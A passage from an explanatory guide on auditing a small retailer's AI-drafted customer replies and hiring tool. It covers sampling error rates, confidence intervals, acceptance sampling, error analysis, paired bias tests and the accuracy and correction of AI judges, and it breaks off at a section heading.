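The calculation behind the owner's test with 50 old emails works for an audit of any size. If a share p of all drafts is wrong and the checker reads n of them, the chance that she finds at least one error is

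1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of drafts contain errors, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. A firm that produces 2,000 drafts a month and checks 100 would therefore find no errors in about one month in eight, even though about 40 of that month's drafts were wrong.

A sample with no errors still puts an upper limit on the error rate. The limit is the error rate p at which n outputs would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors, so the shop solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This 95% upper bound is called the rule of three. For 100 drafts it is about 3%, or 60 wrong drafts a month.

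When the checker does find errors, she needs a 95% confidence interval, which is a range for the true error rate. If the shop drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the error rate in the sample. It works badly for small samples. If a sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the sample had proved that the system never makes errors. Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data sets with known true rates. For samples of 100, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

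They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is available in SciPy, a free software library, and also fits in a spreadsheet:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With 4 errors in 100, p is 0.04, z²/2n is 0.0192, and the part after the ± sign is 0.0429. The bottom of the fraction is 1.0384. The lower end is (0.0592 − 0.0429) ÷ 1.0384, or 1.6%, and the upper end is (0.0592 + 0.0429) ÷ 1.0384, or 9.8%. The Wilson interval is also approximate. For samples of 100 and a true error rate of 4%, it contains the true rate about 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the textbook formula.

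The table gives the Wilson interval for other results:

| Errors in 100 drafts | 95% interval for the error rate | Wrong drafts among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.7% | 0 to 74 |
| 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 4 to 109 |
| 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% | 11 to 140 |
| 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% | 31 to 197 |
| 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% | 82 to 300 |

(For a clean sample, the Wilson interval ends at 3.7% and the rule of three gives 3%. The Wilson interval allows for error in both directions, while the rule of three sets only an upper limit.)

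At 60 euros per error, 31 to 197 wrong drafts cost the shop between about 1,900 and 11,800 euros a month. Reviewing every draft would cost 6,000 euros. Even if reviewers caught every error, this would pay for itself only at an error rate above 5%, which is well inside the interval. The owner therefore can't decide from a single audit whether to review everything, but she can conclude that the system probably gets more than one draft in 100 wrong and fewer than one in ten.

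Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many drafts. Checking 400 drafts would take 20 of the 26 hours the shop has each month. If 16 of them had errors, the interval would run from 2.5% to 6.4%, which still includes 5%.

A firm with very low volume can estimate a month's error rate more precisely from the same number of checks, because it checks a larger share of its outputs. It can multiply the width of the confidence interval by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of outputs checked and N is the month's total. If it checks 100 of 200 outputs, the interval becomes about 30% narrower. For the retailer, which checks 100 of 2,000, the interval narrows by less than 3%.

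### Adding months together

The shop can get a larger sample more easily by combining the results from several months. If it finds 12 errors in 300 drafts over three months, the Wilson interval narrows to between 2.3% and 6.9%. With 48 errors in 1,200 drafts over a year, it narrows to between 3.0% and 5.3%.

These intervals describe the current system only if nothing important changed in the meantime. Suppose the true error rate was 2% in September and October, then rose to 8% in November after the vendor replaced the model. The audits find two, two and eight errors. Together they again give 12 in 300, or 4%, which was not the true rate in any of the three months. The current rate of 8% is outside the pooled interval.

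Before adding together results from different months, the employee should check the dated list of changes and start a new total from the date of any change to the model, the prompt or an important policy. The list includes only the changes she knows about, so she also needs drift detection to tell real changes between months from chance variation.

### Passing or failing a month

Sometimes the owner only needs to decide whether the system is good enough to leave alone. Manufacturers make the same decision about each batch of goods, or lot, using acceptance sampling. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the U.S. military originally used the method to test bullets in the Second World War. Testing used up the bullets, so the military could not test them all, but shipping them untested could have been disastrous in battle.

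The simplest plan sets a sample size n and a permitted number of errors c. If the sample contains more than c errors, the lot fails. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes how to choose n and c. The firm names a low error rate it considers acceptable and a high one it considers unacceptable. The producer's risk is the chance that a lot with the acceptable rate fails, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a lot with the unacceptable rate passes. Firms typically set each risk between 1% and 20%.

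Suppose the retailer considers 2% acceptable and 8% unacceptable, and permits 4 errors in 100 drafts. The chance of passing is the probability of finding 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 errors, which a spreadsheet works out with its binomial function:

| True error rate | Chance that the month passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 95% |
| 4% | 63% |
| 6% | 28% |
| 8% | 9% |

The producer's risk is thus about 5% and the consumer's risk about 9%. If the true rate is 4%, as it is at the retailer, a pass and a fail are not far from equally likely. The shop could permit fewer errors, but then it would investigate more months in which nothing was wrong. With a limit of 4, a pass makes a rate of 8% unlikely but doesn't show that the rate is 2%. NIST points out that acceptance sampling is for deciding about a lot, not for estimating its quality.

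A double sampling plan can save time. The checker reads 50 drafts and passes the month if she finds at most one error, or fails it if she finds five or more. Otherwise she reads another 50 and passes the month if all 100 drafts contain at most four errors. At a true error rate of 2%, she can stop after the first 50 in about three months out of four, which saves her almost two hours a month on average. However, the chance of passing a system with an 8% error rate rises from 9% to 13%, and she has fewer grades to add to the yearly total.

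The comparison with manufacturing fails in several respects. A manufacturer can hold back a production lot, inspect every item if the lot fails a test, and replace the defective ones. The retailer has already sent most of its replies, and reading the other 1,900 drafts would take another 95 hours. A firm that uses AI to extract figures from invoices, however, could hold each batch until it passes. A month of drafts also varies more than a production run from one machine. If the prompt changed on the 24th, a week of bad drafts could go unnoticed among three weeks of good ones.

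Whether a draft is defective is also less certain than whether a bullet fires. Reclassifying two borderline drafts as errors could raise the count from 4 to 6 and turn a pass into a fail. The plan also treats all errors alike, so the shop should add a separate rule that a single critical error fails the month.

Manufacturers may also inspect less after a run of good results, following a principle that Harold Dodge, one of the method's pioneers, described in 1942. This is risky with a rented AI model, because the vendor can suddenly replace it, and the good results would then have come from a different model. For the retailer, a fail is best treated as a signal to look for a cause.

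### Auditing drafts and auditing sent replies

Auditing drafts measures how well the model performs with its prompt and documents, while auditing sent replies also measures the effect of people reviewing some of those drafts. If reviewers correct 30 of the 80 wrong drafts and introduce a mistake into 2 that were right, the shop sends 52 wrong replies. Its error rate is then 4% before review and 2.6% after it.

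The owner needs both figures. The rate after review shows what customers receive and determines what the errors cost. But if the owner tracks only that rate, reviewers' corrections can hide a decline in the drafts until the reviewers are ill or too busy in December.

The same 100 log entries can provide error rates for both the drafts and the final replies. The checker grades each draft and, if a reviewer changed it, the final text too. Most drafts go out unchanged, so this adds only a few minutes. But she should not read much into the difference between the rates. If she finds 4 wrong drafts and 3 wrong replies, the reviewers caught one error out of four, which is far too little evidence to judge their work.

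### Why complaints and flagged drafts cannot replace the sample

Reading complaints takes less work than an audit and reveals problems that mattered to someone, but it misses many errors. The retailer receives about 30 complaints a month. If 20 of these concern a wrong reply, it might conclude that 1% of its drafts are wrong, when the true figure is 4%.

Hospitals have a similar gap. For *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events*, the inspector general of the U.S. health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded cases of patient harm found in its own earlier study. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the survey covered 266 harm events, and 154 hospitals replied. They had not recorded 49% of the events, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had. Hospitals have reporting systems and trained staff,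 while the retailer's customers have no duty to tell it anything, so the retailer probably misses a larger share.

Complaints also give a distorted picture of which errors occur. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will often write again, but one who wrongly receives a refund has no reason to, even though this error costs the shop money directly. Other customers buy elsewhere next time without complaining. Rao and colleagues report a related concern from a participant in the NIST workshops, who said that monitoring of AI incidents depends heavily on which ones reach the news.

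Checking flagged drafts, such as those with low confidence scores, is a better way to find errors but not to estimate the error rate. Suppose the month's 2,000 drafts contain 80 errors, a rate of 4%, and 30 of those errors are in the 200 drafts with the lowest scores. If the shop checks only these 200, it finds an error rate of 15%. If it then assumes that all the other drafts are right, its estimate falls to 1.5%. Either way, it misses the 50 errors in the drafts it didn't check. Choi and colleagues describe this as a form of verification bias, which arises when the selection of cases for checking depends on how likely they are to be wrong.

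Crayton's study shows how much the choice of sample can matter. An automatic scorer flagged responses in which a model made unsupported claims about things that don't exist. In a sample with many difficult cases, the main AI grader confirmed 67% of the flags on responses to a neutral follow-up question. In a balanced sample, it confirmed 23 of 24 (96%). The numbers are small and the ranges around them wide, but Crayton is right that a sample enriched with difficult cases can reveal failures but can't be used to estimate overall accuracy.

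The shop can use confidence scores safely if it draws a random sample from each group and weights each group's error rate by its share of all drafts. In the example, 10% of drafts have an error rate of 15% and 90% have a rate of 2.8%, so the overall rate is 0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 2.8%, or about 4%. This works even if the scores are poorly calibrated.

Sampling by group may improve precision only slightly, though. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of 200 answers by GPT-5.5, a language model, to multiple-choice questions with known answers. The estimates were typically off by 2.46 percentage points when each confidence group was sampled in proportion to its size, and by 4.56 points when all groups had equal shares of the sample. A simple random sample of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points, slightly worse than the proportional sample but much better than the equal one. The retailer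 can keep using a simple random sample to estimate its overall error rate, but extra drafts from one language or product group are useful for finding where errors concentrate.

### Rare and severe errors

Suppose that one draft a month contains another customer's address. The audit sample of 100 drafts has a 5% chance of including it. If the same error occurs every month for a year, there is only a 46% chance that the audits find it at least once. At this rate of one in 2,000, the checker would have to spend 300 hours reading about 6,000 drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing one such error.

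Finding no critical errors in a sample is weak evidence that they are rare. By the rule of three, a month without any in the sample shows only that fewer than about 3% of drafts are critical, which could still mean up to 60 a month. After a year with none in 1,200 checked drafts, the upper bound is 0.25%, or 5 a month. A single draft that led to 5,000 euros in compensation would cost the shop more than all the errors in a normal month, which cost 4,800 euros.

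If the checker finds a critical error, she should look for the cause that day, without waiting for enough cases to calculate a rate. To find critical errors outside the sample, the shop has to search for specific kinds. A leaked address is one of the easier kinds to find, because software can compare the address in every draft with the one in the order record, including in the 1,900 drafts that nobody audits.

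## Finding errors that fall on particular kinds of case

Two shops that each produce 80 wrong drafts in 2,000 have the same 4% error rate in a random audit, but their problems can be quite different. One shop's errors might be scattered, with nothing about an email showing in advance that its draft will be wrong. At the other, many errors might be systematic, meaning that they recur under an identifiable condition, such as a language, a product or a type of question.

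The retailer's errors are partly systematic. About 5% of its drafts, 100 a month, are in Dutch, and 30 of these are wrong, compared with 50 of the other 1,900 (2.6%). Dutch drafts therefore account for 30 of the 80 errors and 1,800 of the 4,800 euros that errors cost each month.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two numbers to decide whether a pattern of errors is worth pointing out to users. Coverage is the share of all errors that fall in the group, which for Dutch is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of right ones, here 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Both should be fairly high for a group to be useful. The group "all emails" has a coverage of 100%, but its error ratio of 0.04 is too low to justify treating any email differently. Stringham and colleagues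 set their cutoff at an error ratio of 0.5, which the Dutch drafts would narrowly miss, but say the right cutoff depends on how serious the consequences of an error are.

Some systems have few such groups, so the retailer might look for a pattern and find none. When Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by skill, GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, had only one group above the cutoff, which contained 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which contained 37.6% of its errors. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) found that the genuine errors of a system that proposed repairs were spread over several categories, and none dominated.

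### Sampling one slice separately

A slice is a defined part of the traffic, such as one language or product group. The monthly audit of 100 random drafts includes about five in Dutch, of which one or two are usually wrong. About one month in five, the audit includes no wrong Dutch drafts.

Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a separate random sample from each slice. The employee filters the log for Dutch, shuffles those entries as she does for the ordinary audit, and reads the first 30, which takes 90 minutes. She should find about nine errors. If she finds nine, the 95% interval for the error rate is 17% to 48%, which is wide, but even the lower end is far above 2.6%.

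When she combines these drafts with the others, she has to weight each slice's error rate by its share of all drafts, as with the groups of confidence scores. Suppose she finds 9 errors in 30 Dutch drafts and 3 in 100 drafts from the rest. Dutch drafts are 5% of the traffic, so the overall rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 3%, or 4.35%. Simply pooling the drafts would give 12 errors in 130, or 9.2%, more than twice the true rate, because Dutch makes up 23% of what she read.

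The employee should choose a few slices, such as language, product group and type of question, before she looks at any errors. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends also watching for new groups of users whom a system may treat differently. The retailer's Dutch customers, who were missing from the owner's test emails in spring, are one such group.

### Error analysis

Often nobody knows which condition to filter for. Error analysis is a way to find candidates by reading failures. According to Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, developers often skip it because they rely too much on scores and the reading takes time. At the retailer it takes about three hours:

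1. Collect about 40 wrong drafts. Three monthly audits supply around 12, and complaints and reviewers' corrections supply the rest. Complaints are a poor basis for an error rate, but they can still suggest causes.
2. Read each draft beside its log entry and write one sentence on what went wrong. "Says the shop pays return postage" is more useful than "inaccurate".
3. Take the notes one at a time, and either add each to an existing group or start a new one.
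4. Count the notes in each group.
5. Write down a suspected cause for the largest groups, and test it on new cases.

Grouping the errors does not identify their causes. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the categories an analyst chooses from the hidden failure modes behind them, and points out that one remedy usually addresses several categories. The retailer's employee might have separate groups for wrong return periods, wrong postage and invented exchange procedures. When she checks the log, she sees that most of these drafts were in Dutch and that the system had retrieved no policy document for them. She suspects that the search tool can't match Dutch words to the shop's English policy files.

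To test this, she first checks whether the correct Dutch drafts also lacked a policy document. If they did, her suspicion is weaker. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated method for diagnosing language models, also pairs failures with the most similar successes, to find where a type of failure begins and ends. Next, she takes 20 English emails that the system answered correctly, translates them into Dutch and runs them. If many of the new drafts are wrong, the language is the likely reason, since little else has changed. After adding a Dutch policy file, she runs the same 20 emails again.

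She should also rerun some English emails, because a fix for one kind of case can make another worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) reports that adding general rules to the prompt cut one small model's score from 26 out of 30 to 9 on a test of answering from supplied documents.

### Mistakes in AI-assisted grouping

A language model can write and group such notes in minutes. Chirkova and colleagues tested this on 297 failures that people had already explained, from tasks such as translation and question answering. The strongest models gave the same explanation as the person in about two-thirds of cases, and the weakest in fewer than a third. Newer models may do better, but the test left out failures with more than one problem, which are probably harder. If a third of the retailer's 40 notes were wrong, those 13 or so notes would be enough to create a false group.

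Finding a pattern across many cases is a separate difficulty. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could find groups of questions that the researchers already knew a model often got wrong. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common came close to recovering the known patterns, but an established method that first clusters similar questions did not. Having only one pattern to find, rather than five, did not make the task easier.

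Automatic methods can also group failures by topic, so that all emails about shoes end up together regardless of what went wrong. *ProbeLLM* avoids this by adding a description of how each output differs from the correct answer before grouping the cases. The retailer can do something similar by pasting the correct answer next to each draft.

A person also has to confirm that the failures are real. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, an AI judge (a language model used to grade outputs) gave low scores to 81 of 1,500 cases. People who read those cases found that a substantial share were differences in wording or level of detail rather than errors. With only 40 failures, the employee can reasonably write the notes herself and ask a model for a second way of grouping them.

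### Comparing outcomes for groups of people

The retailer's other system, which ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, can make errors that fall on one group of people. The simplest check is to compare selection rates, the share of each group that reaches the shortlist.

A program can shortlist two groups at the same rate and still make more errors with one of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the program shortlists 30 of each. If 30 of the men and 50 of the women were qualified, at least 20 qualified women missed out. To find such errors, someone who knows the job reads a random sample of applications, with names and rankings hidden, and marks each applicant as qualified or not. The shop then compares the groups by the share of their qualified applicants that the program left off the shortlist.

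American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule to compare selection rates. Under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a disadvantage that falls on one group. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), in October 2026 the federal employment agency submitted for review a rule that would withdraw the guidelines but leave the underlying statute unchanged. Vendors' bias audits may still use the ratio, so a European buyer can come across it too.

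The rule hardly works with small numbers. Suppose ten men and ten women apply in a month and the program shortlists seven people. The most even split possible is four to three, and three is only 75% of four, so every shortlist breaks the rule. The City of Urbana's *Disparate Impact analysis* (2014) describes an employer that chose five people from 17 men and one woman. Even a random draw would have left the woman out, and so broken the rule, 72% of the time.

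Under the guidelines, a larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. DCI Consulting's *Minuscule Shortfalls* quotes an official answer that advises against enforcement where the numbers are so small that selecting one different person would change the result. At the retailer, replacing one man on the shortlist with a woman would reverse the result.

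Collecting more data reduces false alarms only slowly. If a firm shortlisted 84 people by lottery from 120 men and 120 women over a year, the result would still break the four-fifths rule about 22% of the time. The rule can also miss real differences in large pools, since selection rates of 50% and 42% pass. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* shows how to calculate the exact probability of a false alarm and of a missed difference.

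### Paired applications

A paired test uses invented applicants, so a shop can run it even when it has few real ones. The shop writes an application, makes two copies that differ only in the name, and checks whether the program treats them alike. A single name could have odd associations, so using several for each group is better. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Other markers also work, such as the award or role in an organization that *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) added to hint at the applicant's group.

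The invented applicants should be borderline candidates for the shortlist, since that is where a name is most likely to matter. The shop should submit the copies separately, in random order and through a test account that keeps them apart from real applicants. It should also submit some applications twice unchanged. If the results for identical applications differ as often as the results for copies with different names, the program is merely inconsistent.

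If the program only accepts or rejects, pairs in which both copies get the same decision say nothing about which group it favours. The evidence is in the discordant pairs, where the decisions differ. If b pairs favour one group and c favour the other, McNemar's test calculates

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the name made no difference.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this test to 14 language models. For each model they built 24,024 pairs of invented applicants to real American job adverts, identical except that one name was typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. They then asked the model to answer yes or no to giving each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points and a test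 value of about 186. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference.

A small shop can't detect gaps of that size. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different decisions in 5.8% of pairs, so a test of 100 pairs would produce about six with different decisions. All six would have to favour the same group to make chance an unlikely explanation, because a split of five to one or more uneven happens by chance 22% of the time. With so few differing pairs, the shop should use these coin-toss probabilities instead of McNemar's formula. If the program gives scores, comparing those should reveal more. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found in *Can AI Judge You?* that scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did.

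### Two audits that found little bias

Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But when a model chose between two applicants, the order in which they appeared significantly changed its choice.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reached a similar result on a larger scale. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models. The requests used 12 invented profiles for each of hiring, lending and medical triage, with names that signalled one of four races and one of two genders. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect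 at least comparable to the largest effect linked to race.

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether their test could detect bias. They planted known differences in the triage rankings, and the test measured a large difference of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not distinguish the smallest ones from zero. The retailer can run a similar check by removing a required forklift licence from one copy in some of its pairs. If the program still ranks both copies equally, its equal treatment of different names is little evidence that it is unbiased.

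Their results also suggest that submitting four identical applications side by side under different names is a poor way to test for bias. The models ranked all such applications equal and, when asked what the request was for, usually identified it as a bias test.

The studies differ in models, profiles and prompts, so it is hard to say why Gao and colleagues found gaps where the others found almost none. All three teams sent their own instructions to general-purpose models. A commercial ranking program adds its own prompt and rules, so the retailer can't assume that any of these results applies to such a program. The retailer can at least shuffle the applications before each ranking.

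### When the firm holds no group data

Most small firms don't record applicants' ethnicity or health, and data protection law gives them good reason not to. Paired tests should come first, because they don't need any real person's data. The shop can also ask the vendor for its latest bias audit, including the number of people in each group, since a ratio reported without those numbers could be based on a handful of applicants.

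For customer emails, the shop can compare errors across categories it already records, such as language and delivery country. It should not guess customers' or applicants' ethnicity from their names, because the guesses would often be wrong and would create sensitive records about people who never supplied that information.

### Why many slices produce false findings

The more slices a firm checks, the more likely it is that one looks bad by chance. Suppose the retailer's audit finds 4 errors in 100 drafts, and the employee sorts the drafts by weekday, product, length of email and so on. A slice of 10 drafts has about a 5% chance of containing at least two of the four errors, even if the errors are randomly distributed. If she looks at 20 slices of that size, she should expect about one to show an error rate of 20% or more by chance.

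Researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence when they make more comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, so their threshold fell to 0.36%, and two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names were no longer significant. The retailer has only four errors, so its results would hardly ever meet such a threshold, and it needs new data.

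The employee draws 30 unread drafts from each of the one or two most suspicious slices. She decides in advance that four or more errors in a slice will count as a problem. If the slice has the ordinary error rate of 4%, this happens about 3% of the time. If its true rate is 30%, as for the Dutch drafts, it happens 99% of the time. She must leave the drafts that raised the suspicion out of the new count, because she chose the slice for their errors. If the slice has fewer than 30 unread drafts, she can wait a month for more, provided the model and prompt stay the same.

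But a fresh sample can't correct an unfair comparison. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups had received different applications. The difference shrank to 0.01 on applications that both groups shared. Dutch customers might likewise ask more questions about returns, which are harder to answer in any language. The employee should compare Dutch and English emails about returns before blaming the language.

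## Automatic checks and AI judges

An employee who audits 100 drafts a month leaves 1,900 unread. Software can check every draft, either by applying fixed rules or by having a second language model grade it. Rules cost less and fail in more predictable ways, so the shop should start with them.

### Rules that need no model

A rule compares something in the output with something the firm already knows. A firm that uses AI to read invoices can check that every required field has a value and that the line items and tax add up to the total. An invoice can pass both checks and still end up under the wrong supplier. The retailer's drafts are free text, so its rules have to look for particular numbers, links and phrases:

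| Rule | What the software does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Order facts | Compares every price, date and order number in the draft with the order record | "It should reach you in a couple of days"; correct facts about the wrong parcel |
| Policy figures | Compares every number of days and every postage charge with the current policy | "Yes, you can still send it back", which contains no number |
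| Sources | Opens each link and looks up each product the draft names | A working link to a page that contradicts the draft, as in the Air Canada case |
| Forbidden promises | Searches for phrases such as "guarantee", "compensation" and "free replacement" | "You won't have to pay a cent"; it also flags "we can't guarantee" |

The policy rule would have stopped the draft that gave the jacket's buyer 30 days only if someone had entered the new 14-day limit. A rule that took its limit from the same outdated file as the drafting system would have passed the draft.

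Before switching the rules on, the employee can test them on the 300 drafts from three monthly audits, 12 of which are wrong. If the rules flag nine drafts and three of those are wrong, they find a quarter of the errors, with two false alarms for each error found. Running them on the other drafts costs almost nothing. She can drop any rule that produces only false alarms.

A firm can extend the rules by having a language model extract the promised date or refund for code to compare, but this doesn't always help. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested the approach in *JEV-as-a-Judge* on 150 replies to multiple-choice questions. A judge called JEV agreed with the existing labels on 91.3% of replies when it graded them directly, and on 86.0% when it only extracted the answer for code to compare. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that extraction improved agreement.

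### Building an AI judge

No search rule can tell whether a reply answers the customer's question. An AI judge can attempt this, because it reads the email and the draft together. The shop could build one in an afternoon:

1. Ask one narrow question per judgement. The retailer needs four: does the draft contradict the order record, does it contradict the policy, does it promise something the shop doesn't offer, and does it leave a question unanswered? A draft fails if it fails any of them.
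2. Use the employees' own written definition of error. Netflix does this for the judges that check its recommendation texts, according to Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*. The guidelines for human raters are also the first version of the judge's instructions.
3. Supply the evidence, which here means the order record and the current policy.
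4. Add a few examples from the list of rulings, especially borderline ones.
5. Ask for a one-sentence reason and an answer of "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the third option because it reduces invented verdicts.
6. Test the judge on drafts that people have graded and that nobody used while writing the prompt.

The instructions for the policy question might read:

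> Compare the draft with the returns policy below. Fail it if it states or implies a time limit, cost or condition that differs from the policy. Do not fail it for clumsy wording. If the policy does not cover the customer's case, answer "cannot tell".

False alarms add up across questions. If each of the four judges passes 98.7% of correct drafts and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 95% of correct drafts pass all four. Some questions also need splitting further. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe judges at Meta that each answer one yes-or-no question. To find missing information, the software lists the customer's separate requests, then judges them one by one. This would suit emails that ask about size and colour.

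The last step needs the most discipline, because if the employee rewords the prompt until the judge gets all her graded drafts right, those drafts no longer show how it will do on new ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even glancing at disagreements and adjusting the prompt as a form of cheating. The employee can split the 40 wrong drafts from her error analysis at random, using 20 to write the prompt and 20 to test it. She can take 100 right drafts for the test from past audits, so nobody has to grade anything new.

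### How accurate judges are, by task

Li, Miao and colleagues compared 17 judges. The table gives the accuracy of three of them, where GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's most capable released model and GPT-4.1 mini an older, cheap one:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two ordinary replies | 92.5% | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Choose the correct answer to a hard problem in a specialist subject, logic, mathematics or coding | 93.1% | 88.9% | 64.0% |
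| Decide whether an answer agrees with supplied evidence | 88.4% | 87.6% | 86.1% |
| Decide whether a final answer matches the reference | 96.7% | 94.7% | 84.0% |

Checking a draft against an order record is most like the third task, where the cheap model was only 2.3 points behind the best one. The difference in price is larger. Four questions on 2,000 drafts make 8,000 judgements a month, which at the measured fees would cost about 97 dollars with GPT-6 Astra and 3 dollars with GPT-4.1 mini. (Longer emails and policies would cost more.)

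Some of the apparent errors in the third row come from faulty labels in the test. In a subset of 240 answers, a team member regraded those that JEV or GPT-6 Astra had apparently got wrong. Of the 26 that both had apparently got wrong, 24 had labels that the evidence did not support. With corrected labels, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.3% on the subset.

AI judges are much less accurate on longer texts, and even less accurate when they have no reference to check the text against. On summaries of supplied documents, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 matched the test's labels 69% to 70% of the time. On general answers without a reference, they matched human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, barely better than chance, yet their average reported confidence was above 90%. A retailer that asks a judge "is this a good reply?" without attaching the policy is in much the same position, because the judge has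 no reference for the reply.

In medicine, too, how well AI judges agree with people depends on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for partly structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The studies measured agreement in different ways, so these ranges are only a rough guide. In the complex cases, physicians agreed with each other about as little as they agreed with the AI judge, so a better model would not have helped much.

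### Biases

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* lists four biases in AI judges, which tend to prefer the option they see first, longer answers, assertive answers, and answers from their own model family. The first bias doesn't apply to the retailer's judge, because it grades one draft at a time instead of comparing two.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges prefer longer responses. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on a standard set of conversations, about a tenth of the effects found in studies from 2023. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested still preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Elaborate writing can also hide mistakes. In tests by Li, Miao and colleagues, JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6% when the wrong answer in a pair was the more elaborately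 written one, although GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. The retailer can check its own judge by adding two polite, confident sentences to ten wrong drafts and seeing whether any now pass.

*Judging the Judges* found that judges' preference for output from their own model family varied from model to model. Li, Akhtar and colleagues worry that a judge and a system built on the same kind of model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so both would accept the same false statement and their agreement would look like accuracy. This concern rests more on argument than on measurement, and it applies less to a shop whose judge is given the right answer. Using another vendor's model for the judge is a cheap precaution, though it means sending customers' emails to a second company.

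### Correcting the judge's count

A judge that answers pass or fail can be measured by its sensitivity, the share of wrong drafts it flags, and its specificity, the share of correct drafts it passes. Suppose the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. These figures are realistic for the task, since JEV caught 80.1% of the false answers and accepted 94.4% of the correct ones in Li, Miao and colleagues' evidence test.

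The judge flags 64 of the month's 80 wrong drafts and 96 (5%) of the 1,920 right ones. Only 40% of the 160 drafts it flags are therefore wrong, and it flags 8% of all drafts when only 4% are wrong. Reviewing every draft pays for itself only if the error rate is above 5%, so if the owner mistook the 8% for the error rate, she would wrongly conclude that she should review them all.

She would not notice a problem from the judge's high rate of overall agreement with the ground truth. The judge agrees on 94.4% of drafts, but a judge that passed every draft would agree on 96%.

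The flagged rate has two parts, real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the retailer, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%. The formula comes from 1978 work on medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their simulations, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. With 2,000 drafts, the retailer's uncorrected interval would be narrow, from 6.9% to 9.3%, but it would exclude the true rate.

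### What a few human grades do to the correction

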